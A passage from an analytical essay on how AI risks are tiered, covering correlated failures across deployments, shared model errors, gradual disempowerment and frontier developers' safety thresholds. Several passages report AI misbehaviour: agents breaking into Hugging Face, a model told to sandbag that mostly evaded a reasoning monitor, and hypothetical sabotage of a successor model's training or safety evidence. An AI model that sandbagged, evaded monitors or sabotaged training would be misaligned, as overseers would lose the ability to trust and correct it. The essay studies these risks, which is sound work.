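The strongest defence of the principle's ranking is that people can learn from frequent errors before most of the harm is done. The refund agent makes more than 300 mistakes a day. A company that finds the fault within a week loses about $93,000, compared with $4.8 million if the fault continues for a year. The payments agent's first mistake could cost the full $250,000. It is reasonable to spend more on preventing harms that can occur in full before anyone has a chance to correct the fault.

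OpenAI's record gives this reply some support. The company estimates that a 2025 update to GPT-5 cut undesirable responses by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide, and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. If the 65% cut lasted while weekly users grew from 800 million to one billion, the number of such responses would still fall by about 56%. OpenAI did not say how often these responses occurred before the update, so we cannot tell how many remain.

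But OpenAI knew what to look for and built detectors for it. Diffuse harm often has no clear sign to look for. A reviewer would have to read about 17,000 random conversations to be 95% sure of seeing one case of the regretted messages that Sharma and colleagues found. User ratings might not help either. Sharma and colleagues found that people who had adopted false beliefs rated those conversations more favourably than average, presumably because they still thought the beliefs were true. A company that trained its chatbot on these ratings could make the problem worse while its satisfaction scores improved.

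Correction can also fail because the warning arrives too late. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested a feature that alerts parents to dangerous conversations. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI responded that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, and that most of the tests probably ended before then. The testers said some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a parent who set up the feature during a crisis might get no alert that evening.

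### Whether product law and quality control already cover this

Factories have inspected samples for a century to deal with small, frequent defects, and the same method suits the refund agent well. A random sample of 2,000 cases would contain about ten errors, or about 20 if the error rate doubled. An ordinary audit team could do this without a new theory of AI risk. A company that already samples this way can tier its AI controls by worst outcome without missing the refund losses, because the audits cover them.

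However, quality control needs a standard for what counts as a defect. An auditor can look up the correct refund, but there is no correct level of sympathy in a reply about a quarrel with a friend. The company also has to want to find the errors. Overpaid refunds show up as losses in its accounts, whereas underpaid ones look like savings unless customers complain.

Product liability law is supposed to give companies that motive. Seven families sued OpenAI in November 2025, the Pulitzer Center reports, alleging that weak safeguards contributed to severe mental-health crises, including deaths by suicide. OpenAI says a court has since brought together a number of mental-health cases in one California proceeding, and lawyers plan to file more. These cases concern severe harm to identifiable people, the kind of harm courts are best equipped to handle.

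Small losses are much harder to bring to court. Few people would sue over $40, so they need to combine their claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple tried to bring a group claim over a charge of $30.22, but the US Supreme Court upheld a contract that required each customer to go to arbitration alone. Where group claims are possible, the law can cover the refund agent's errors reasonably well. A slight fall in satisfaction with one's friends would still be hard to address in court, because no individual could prove that a chatbot caused it.

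Some of the people harmed are not users. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude called a user's partner "abusive" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side, and told the user to leave. The partner has no account, may never see the conversation, and cannot rate it poorly or report it.

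## When separate actions fail together or interact

Multiplying gives the right total for the refund agent's errors, but it gives the wrong one when failures share a cause, when one action changes what another can do, or when each failure leaves society less able to cope with the next. In these cases, every item can have the right score and controls while the total risk is still too high, contrary to Premise 4.

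### One flaw in 10,000 deployments

Suppose an AI agent has 10,000 deployments, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing this month, and each failure costs $50,000. The failures might be independent, or they might all come from one flaw in the underlying model, so that either every deployment fails or none does. The last row of the table uses the earlier cut-off of 1 in 100,000.

| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
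|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given deployment fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Realistic worst outcome for all deployments together | $400,000 | $500 million |

Each deployment is in Tier 1 in both columns when scored alone, because $50,000 is below the $100,000 boundary. The deployments are in Tier 2 when scored together if they fail independently, and in Tier 3 if they share the flaw. Expected harm is $50,000 a month in both cases, so it would not show this difference.

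With the shared flaw, the company also has a 99% chance of going ten years without a single failure, which would look reassuring. Independent failures would occur about once a month, so the company could learn from them.

Even if a shared flaw accounts for only 1% of each deployment's risk, it raises the chance of ten or more failures about tenfold, to 1 in 900,000. In most of those cases, every deployment fails at once.

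A single flaw in ordinary software can already make many computers fail together. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. AI agents have a similar weakness. Reid and colleagues point out that companies can start many copies of an agent from one specification, and every copy inherits that specification's flaws.

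### Scoring the whole fleet

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, US Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee (2026) sort agents by autonomy, reversibility and blast radius, much as other tiering schemes do, then simulate what happens when many agents share a model. Raising the correlation between agents from 0.55 to 0.80 broke none of their limits on a single episode of an agent's work, but correlation greatly affected the whole fleet's losses. For 256 agents, the reserve needed to cover all but the worst 1% of cases was $153 per agent if failures were independent and $782 if the agents shared a model. These numbers are illustrative and were not estimated from real agents.

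They also prove that adding more agents cannot dilute a shared shock. Suppose each agent loses *μ* on average from its own errors and a further *M* whenever the shock occurs, which has probability *p* of 1% or less. As the fleet grows, the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of cases approaches:

100 × *p* × *M* + *μ*

In the example above, the shared flaw makes this $500 per deployment, however many deployments there are. If failures are independent, it falls towards the expected loss of $5 as the number of deployments grows. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want companies to set limits for the fleet as well as for each episode.

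A company that runs the whole fleet can repair its assessment this way, but it still has to decide what to do about the risk. It could use several models, but the others may be less reliable. If the second-best model has a 3-in-10,000 chance of a flaw that disables all its copies, moving half the deployments to it would halve the largest likely loss, to $250 million, but double the expected number of failures from one to two. The fleet would still be in Tier 3. Releasing each update to 100 deployments first may be a better control, if any flaw shows up quickly.

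### Different models, similar mistakes

Switching to a different model helps less if the new model makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how models answered multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their makers and designs differed. A company that picks the two best models on the market may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

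Newer studies find the same pattern on other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between models, *φ*, into a number of effectively independent votes:

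effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

With *k* = 9 models and *φ* = 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 2.6. A model counted as wrong when it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. People were divided on some items, so part of the overlap in errors may reflect ambiguous questions.

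An assessor cannot work out how often every model fails at once from the correlations between pairs, even if those correlations are accurate. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions, and any two are both wrong on a quarter. All three fail together on a quarter of questions if the number of wrong models is always odd, but on none if it is always even. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proves the general result and gives evidence that it matters in practice. The 67 models Chen tested all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics questions, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 questions, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong.

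Similar mistakes are a particular problem when one AI system checks another. Suppose one system accepts 10% of false claims and its checker accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of false claims. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the exact formula:

both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

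They found an average error correlation *ρ* of 0.26 between models from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activations. At that correlation, both systems in the example would accept 2.2% of false claims, more than four times the share an assessor would get by multiplying their separate error rates. Choosing the checker from a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method, that share rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered about as much as the correlation.

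These studies show that an assessor should not treat failures as independent just because the models come from different companies. However, the studies measure wrong answers on tests, and two models that miss the same legal question will not necessarily delete data around the same time. Deployments also differ in their tools and inputs.

Correlation can create a harm that no single deployment would cause. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each use a language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. When 20 employers chose models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers' interview decisions had been independent. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap may not all be due to error. But each employer rejects 75% of applicants in both cases, and its assessment of its own deployment would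 look the same.

### Permissions that are harmless until combined

An assessor who scores permissions one at a time can miss what they allow together. For example, an agent could email salary records to a stranger by mistake only if it can both read the records and send external email. People can also combine requests that each look harmless to get help with something harmful.

ARC might catch this within one agent, because it scores how the agent chains actions and what other systems it can reach. It is less likely to catch it when two agents hold one permission each and can message each other, because the two-agent system gets the higher of the agents' tiers, and both may be low.

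Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, warn of actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous" and recommend several layers of containment. Inner layers, such as file isolation, limit what one action can reach. Outer layers, such as budget caps, can also limit the combined effect of many actions.

A larger unit of assessment helps here too, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 possible pairs and more than a million possible combinations. Assessors can ban certain pairs outright instead of assessing every combination. Reid and colleagues note that human organisations already separate duties so that nobody can both start and approve an important action. A company could let one agent create payments and another approve them. If both run on the same model, though, the approver may miss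 the same errors that the first agent makes.

Later steps in a chain do not reliably correct errors made in earlier ones. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a system in which one agent planned, another carried out the plan and a third reviewed the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

### Why a limit on each action does not limit the total

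*The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives an example with 50 agents, each buying stock for one product line. Each agent can place orders of up to $50,000, and the business can tolerate up to $250,000 of unhedged exposure in a day. If every agent places one full order, the total is $2.5 million, ten times that daily limit, although no agent has broken a rule. In the paper's own comparison, controls that checked each order separately let exposure reach 2.4 times the limit.

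The risks are also linked, because one fall in demand could leave the business with unsold stock in all 50 product lines at once. A running total shared by all the agents would solve the problem within the company.

No company can keep such a total for its competitors. In *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) describe the "Quant Meltdown" of August 2007, when one or more large funds had to sell shares quickly. The sales moved prices and caused losses at many other funds that held similar shares but had no formal connection to the sellers. Those funds did not use modern AI agents, but agents that learn from the same public data could crowd into the same trades. In a simulation with two trading agents and synthetic data, they found that crowding raised the risk of simultaneous large losses from 39.2% to 79.3%. The 2007 losses are better evidence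 for the mechanism than the simulation, which only illustrates how large the effect could be.

### How failures spread between agents

Failures can also pass from one agent to another, for example through shared tools or passwords. Nagaraj and Lee model this with a branching ratio, which is the average number of links per agent multiplied by the chance that a failure crosses a link. Below 1, an outbreak usually dies out. Above 1, it can reach a share *S* of a large fleet, where:

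*S* = 1 − e^(−ratio × *S*)

Suppose each agent has ten links. If a failure crosses each link 8% of the time, each failed agent causes 0.8 further failures on average, and an outbreak affects about five agents on average, however large the fleet is. At 15%, each failed agent causes 1.5 further failures, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches 58% of the fleet. A modest change in how agents connect can therefore let a local fault spread through much of the fleet, even if no agent's permissions change.

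Splitting the fleet into four isolated groups would limit an outbreak that starts in one place to about 15% of all agents. The model assumes random links, but in a real company many agents may depend on one message board or password store, which would make spread easier.

Agents can also amplify a shock by reacting to each other. Nagaraj and Lee show that a shared shock does twice as much damage if each agent's losses rise by half of any rise in its peers' average. Using different models does not fully prevent this, because agents that defer to each other more under stress can still fail together.

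### Who could assess the larger unit

Whether scoring a larger unit fixes the assessment depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. When one organisation runs every agent, it can score the whole system and change any part of it. When several organisations share a platform, they can agree on common rules, but each has its own interests and cannot fully inspect the others' agents. On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents.

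A company can therefore fix these problems within its own fleet of 10,000 deployments, its agents' permissions and its total orders. If the 10,000 deployments belong to 10,000 companies, each may correctly report a worst outcome of $50,000, and only the model's developer or a regulator is in a position to see that the total is $500 million. The calculation is no harder at that level, but whoever does it needs the data and the power to act on the result.

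### Losing the ability to recover

In the examples so far, someone could describe the larger failure in advance. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers a slower process in which AI wears down society's ability to recover. The paper calls this the "accumulative" account of how AI might cause human extinction or a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects, and contrasts it with the usual "decisive" account.

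| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems that each cause local disruption |
| Spread | Rapidly, into almost everything society depends on | Through particular groups of connected systems |
| Why recovery fails | The AI gains power faster than anyone can stop it | Disruptions amplify each other and weaken society until a further shock causes collapse |

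The decisive account fits a tiering scheme fairly well, since an assessor who finds it realistic can put the most capable models in the top tier. The accumulative account does not fit, because the harm from each disruption depends on how many others society is already dealing with.

Suppose a country's institutions can handle ten serious disruptions a month. They can deal with all of them if eight occur a month, but if twelve occur, the backlog grows by two a month, and by more if the strain reduces their capacity. Each disruption would get the same score in both cases.

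Kasirzadeh illustrates the account with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a joint response and wars follow. Any sensible scheme would put the attack itself in the top tier. The smaller harms matter because they leave society unable to recover from it. The scenario shows how these harms could combine, but gives no reason to think they probably will.

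The claim that disruptions reinforce each other faster than societies repair them is the most doubtful part of the argument. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19's rapid global effects showed. But most economies recovered from Covid-19, and the same connections helped scientists share data and develop vaccines quickly. Kasirzadeh also accepts that partial recoveries may happen along the way.

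Another objection is that the process is too complex to predict. Kasirzadeh replies that this is a reason to monitor it, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing what they find. Such monitoring could give useful warnings, but it would not yet let an assessor set a tier boundary, because nobody knows how much disruption would be too much.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slow loss that does not require a collapse at all. Their argument has five steps:

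1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and participation.
2. AI will replace people in more and more of these roles, and competition will punish organisations that hold back.
3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and votes and consumer choices lose some of their force.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, since whoever holds economic power can influence politics and culture.
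5. People could therefore lose control of their institutions permanently, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

The second step is plausible wherever AI does a job better or more cheaply, although people may still prefer human judges, teachers or carers. The first and third steps are harder to establish. Governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are often less accountable to their citizens, which supports the argument. But Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich from oil, and pensioners have considerable political influence in many countries though few of them work.

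One could reply that Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and that pensioners live in states that still need workers. If so, much depends on whether institutions built while people's labour is needed will keep working once it no longer is. There is little historical evidence on this, because no large society has yet run without most of its people's labour.

### Whether societies would adapt

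Critics can point out that societies have survived huge losses of work before. Farming once employed most workers but now employs a few per cent in rich countries. People moved into other jobs, and many also gained the vote, trade unions and public pensions. A slow change leaves time for similar reforms, such as taxing AI profits or requiring that a human make certain decisions.

This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But when workers won those earlier reforms, employers still needed their labor, so a strike was a serious threat. If AI could also do the new jobs, people would have to rely more on the vote and the law, which would weaken too if the argument is right. Adaptation is therefore more likely to succeed if it starts early, but slow changes may not alarm people enough to start it.

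Choosing a larger unit does not fix the assessment in this case, because the unit would be a whole society, with no record of comparable failures and no agreed line between useful delegation and lost control. A company also could not use a society-wide score to decide how to control its invoice agent, which saves money, may harm nobody and adds almost nothing to the trend. A government could still track the trend, for example through the share of national income that goes to wages, and act on the total. Governments already act on a total when they tax carbon, without claiming that any one car journey is dangerous.

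## How frontier AI developers choose their thresholds

Tracking AI's effects on a whole society would take years to set up. Until then, the companies that develop the most capable models largely decide for themselves when a model needs stricter safeguards. They publish their rules in documents often called responsible scaling policies, after the one Anthropic first issued in 2023. They usually assess a model as a whole, so one threshold has to cover every use customers might later find for it.

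### From threat model to safeguard

These policies link a way that a model could cause severe harm to a test and a set of safeguards. In the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published in April 2025, the steps for biological weapons are roughly these:

1. **Threat model.** Someone with basic technical training uses the model to make a known biological weapon.
2. **Capability threshold.** The model gives such a person meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI calls this level "High".
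3. **Evaluation.** OpenAI tests, for example, whether the model can troubleshoot laboratory work as well as experts can.
4. **Safeguard.** If the model reaches High, OpenAI must secure it against theft and add protections against misuse before release.

A group of OpenAI's own staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of its board oversees them.

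OpenAI's upper level, "Critical", covers capabilities that open a new route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". A model at this level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI treats a lack of precedent as a reason for more caution, unlike British pandemic planners, who took it as a reason to expect less harm.

### Compute, capability, outcome and risk

A developer or regulator can set a threshold on four different quantities.

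| Quantity | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training took more than 10^26 operations | A more efficient developer can reach the same abilities with less |
| Capability | The model can help a novice make a known weapon | It leaves out how often anyone would try |
| Outcome | An event kills thousands of people | Someone has to predict the event before it happens |
| Risk | The chance of such an event is above 1 in 10,000 a year | Nobody can yet estimate the chance well |

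OpenAI decides which harms matter by their outcome, but safeguards begin when a model reaches a given capability. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about complying with AI laws, that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The Preparedness Framework also has no numerical threshold for risk. Two models that can give a novice the same help reach the same capability level, even if one is available only to vetted laboratories and the other can be downloaded by anyone and so poses a very different risk. OpenAI accounts for this difference later, when it judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

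### What OpenAI counts as severe

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold is much higher than the human one. US agencies typically value preventing one death at about $13 million, so 2,000 deaths equate to about $26 billion. A $100 billion cyberattack would be almost four times as bad by that measure but would fall short of "hundreds of billions". The $200 billion cyber event that Henderson and colleagues expected about once in 206 years would barely meet the threshold.

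OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures cover many smaller harms. The definition leaves open whether the thousands of victims must come from one event. If a chatbot with a billion users caused three extra deaths a year per million users, 3,000 people would die each year, but no single event would kill thousands.

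### The five criteria

A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", with its own thresholds, only if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale defined above.
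- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could have caused the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using tools from around 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

"Plausible" here means causally describable, the second of the four meanings of "realistic" discussed earlier. It has no probability cut-off, so an assessor cannot exclude an outcome merely by calling it unlikely. That makes it much more inclusive than the AEC's "credible". The other criteria exclude more outcomes than plausibility does.

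The "measurable" criterion can exclude a harm because it is hard to test for, however large the harm is. The criterion has a practical justification, since a threshold that nobody can test will not reliably trigger anything. But a developer without a good test still needs some other basis for choosing safeguards. It could, for example, apply them to every model above a certain level of general ability.

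OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the criteria as a way to find the risks the company most needs to prepare for in advance. That helps explain the criterion "instantaneous or irremediable", because a slow harm that people can repair leaves time to respond later. A slow harm can still qualify if it cannot be undone. The criterion excludes harm that is both slow and repairable, on the assumption that somebody will notice and repair it. Yet users who had adopted false beliefs in conversations with Claude tended to rate those conversations favourably, so the usual warning signs of such harm may be missing.

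The table applies the criteria to harms from earlier sections. The judgements are not OpenAI's, and some are debatable.

| Harm | Criterion most likely to exclude it |
|---|---|
| A novice makes a known biological weapon with a model's help | None |
| One flaw makes 10,000 agents fail together and costs $500 million | Severe |
| Chatbots make many people slightly less satisfied with their friendships | Severe; instantaneous or irremediable |
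| People gradually lose control of their institutions | Measurable |

A larger correlated failure, costing $500 billion, would meet the severity criterion but still fit awkwardly in OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI tracks what a model can do, and failing in thousands of places at once is not a capability. The danger depends on how many organisations rely on the model, which testing the model alone cannot measure.

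OpenAI's framework covers some of the ways that harms accumulate and risks interact. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by removing the bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks, even if each attack is of a familiar kind. OpenAI also warned in the framework that a model that has strong hacking skills and can pursue long tasks alone might get past its isolation or monitoring, which would weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk. It wrote this 15 months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment" of models rated High in cybersecurity, but a test run may not count as deployment.

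### Research Categories and persuasion

OpenAI puts some capabilities that fail the criteria into "Research Categories". It develops threat models and tests for these but sets no High or Critical level. The five categories cover a model's ability to act alone over long periods, deliberately do badly on tests (sandbagging), survive and copy itself without help, undermine safeguards, and help with nuclear or radiological weapons.

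OpenAI's decision not to track the nuclear category shows the effect of requiring measurability. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, so measurability is not its only reason. If a model turns out to have the capability, OpenAI plans to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government.

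The five categories can also affect models that OpenAI already tracks. If a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category and can also undermine safeguards, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work. This is a useful exception to scoring each capability alone. But none of the categories covers small harms to many users or failures shared by many deployments.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in the first version of its framework, but removed it in 2025 because it did not fit the new criteria. The company did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

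This argument has some merit. Fortune (2025) notes that a persuasive chatbot is not necessarily dangerous, and cites research in which conversations with one led people to question conspiracy theories. Also, no single company can stop an influence campaign that can use other models. But the same is true of cyberattacks, which OpenAI still tracks. A more likely explanation is that the harm from persuasion is usually gradual and hard to attribute, and the criteria favour sudden harms with a clear cause.

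OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, brings persuasion back by including harmful manipulation. The company now manages manipulation as a serious risk under this framework, though its other framework still leaves it out.

### How Astra became Critical

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. A model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

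OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It began tightening security at once, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level. By contrast, uncertainty did not make TEPCO more cautious before the Fukushima disaster.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke through the defences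 of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

These results are strong evidence of dangerous ability, but they do not settle how many systems count as "many", so OpenAI had to make a judgement. It chose the stricter tier. A vague threshold can therefore work reasonably well if the people applying it lean towards caution, but it would give much less protection if they were less careful.

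The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of Critical models until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records the model's release on 3 September, less than a month after the first warning. OpenAI could reply that it had specified the safeguards by then and published a detailed account of them, but the company itself set the standard and decided whether it had met it.

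Some of OpenAI's evidence for the safeguards was encouraging. Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help in one test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards targeted off-limits systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But a limited number of tests cannot rule out rare attempts, and OpenAI acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not prove reliability in other settings.

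OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would do badly by choice, but OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did. This affects every capability threshold, because a low score is then weaker evidence that a model is below the threshold.

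### The rewrite OpenAI announced

OpenAI published the framework in 2025 expecting to update it before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, with Astra close to that level, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach and would change the framework to cover training and deployment together. It also promised to involve outside organisations. It then released Astra under the existing framework.

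OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December. Its *Safety* news page lists no such document among its announcements from 7 October to 9 November. On 18 November the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its defences from research to release. The new version was meant to cover the same range, but this post explains current practice.

Accounts also differ on who will maintain the framework. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

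### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Anthropic used to tie its thresholds more closely to promises. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), it committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which got stricter as models became more capable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

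Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are not hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

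A Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones. For each threat, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Assessing models together gives Anthropic a better chance of noticing risks that add up, but readers can no longer check whether it followed a simple rule linking one threshold to one required set of safeguards.

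Anthropic says it made the change because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In effect, Anthropic accepts that Premise 4 can fail across an industry, since one company's good controls do not make the total risk acceptable.

Anthropic's argument justifies a weaker promise much better for misuse than for accidents, unless a pause would also make its competitors less careful. If five developers each create an independent 1% chance a year of a catastrophic accident, the total chance is about 4.9%. If one of them stops, it falls to about 3.9%, even if the others continue. But if the danger is a terrorist who can use any of the five models, strong safeguards on one model hardly change the risk, because the terrorist picks another.

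The policy limits this argument. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's contribution looks small next to that of other companies' models. If comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

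OpenAI has a similar clause. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the competitor, although this requires little if the competitor has almost no safeguards. Fortune reports that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

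### Anthropic's "realistic" attackers

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs, because the company is focusing on teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors".

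Here "realistic" describes the attacker rather than the outcome, but it still affects where the threshold falls, because a team with fewer resources needs more help from the model. If some real teams are stronger than the one Anthropic assumes, a model could be dangerous in their hands before it crosses the threshold. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, and stating it openly lets outsiders challenge it.

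Assumptions about attackers can also change with little notice. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that it amended a footnote in May 2025 on which attackers its third-level security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so the standard covered fewer attackers under the same name. The 2026 policy is more demanding at its highest threshold and recommends protection even against a company's own chief executive.

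### Two thresholds that register compounding

Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies when an AI system has enough access and ability that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a way that nobody could reverse. The system does not have to cause the catastrophe itself. For example, a model that helps train its successor might tamper with the training or with the evidence that the successor is safe.

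A scheme that scored this act by its immediate damage might put it in the lowest tier, because there would be none. But if the act raised the chance of a later catastrophe from 1% to 3%, the added expected harm would be 2% of the harm from that catastrophe, which could far exceed the harm from an ordinary cyberattack. The threshold corrects one failure of Premise 1 by requiring assessors to consider what the act makes possible later.

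The other threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double speed would then bring a gain of roughly 9 × 9, or 81 times. The baseline is the fastest progress that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

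This threshold accounts for compounding because better AI can speed up the research that produces still better AI. Anthropic also notes that faster progress would bring the other threats on its list sooner. But the threshold covers only one feedback loop, and the next acceleration may begin before Anthropic detects a doubling. Anthropic tries to reduce this delay by counting expected doublings as well as observed ones.

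Earlier thresholds for AI research had already become hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the relevant threshold, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had therefore promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is sensible when a threshold is hard to measure, because the extra scrutiny no longer depends on proving that a model has crossed it.

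### Google DeepMind's expected harm

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the misuse levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Other levels cover models that could accelerate or automate AI research. A more exploratory set covers models that might understand their situation well enough, and act stealthily enough, to undermine human control.

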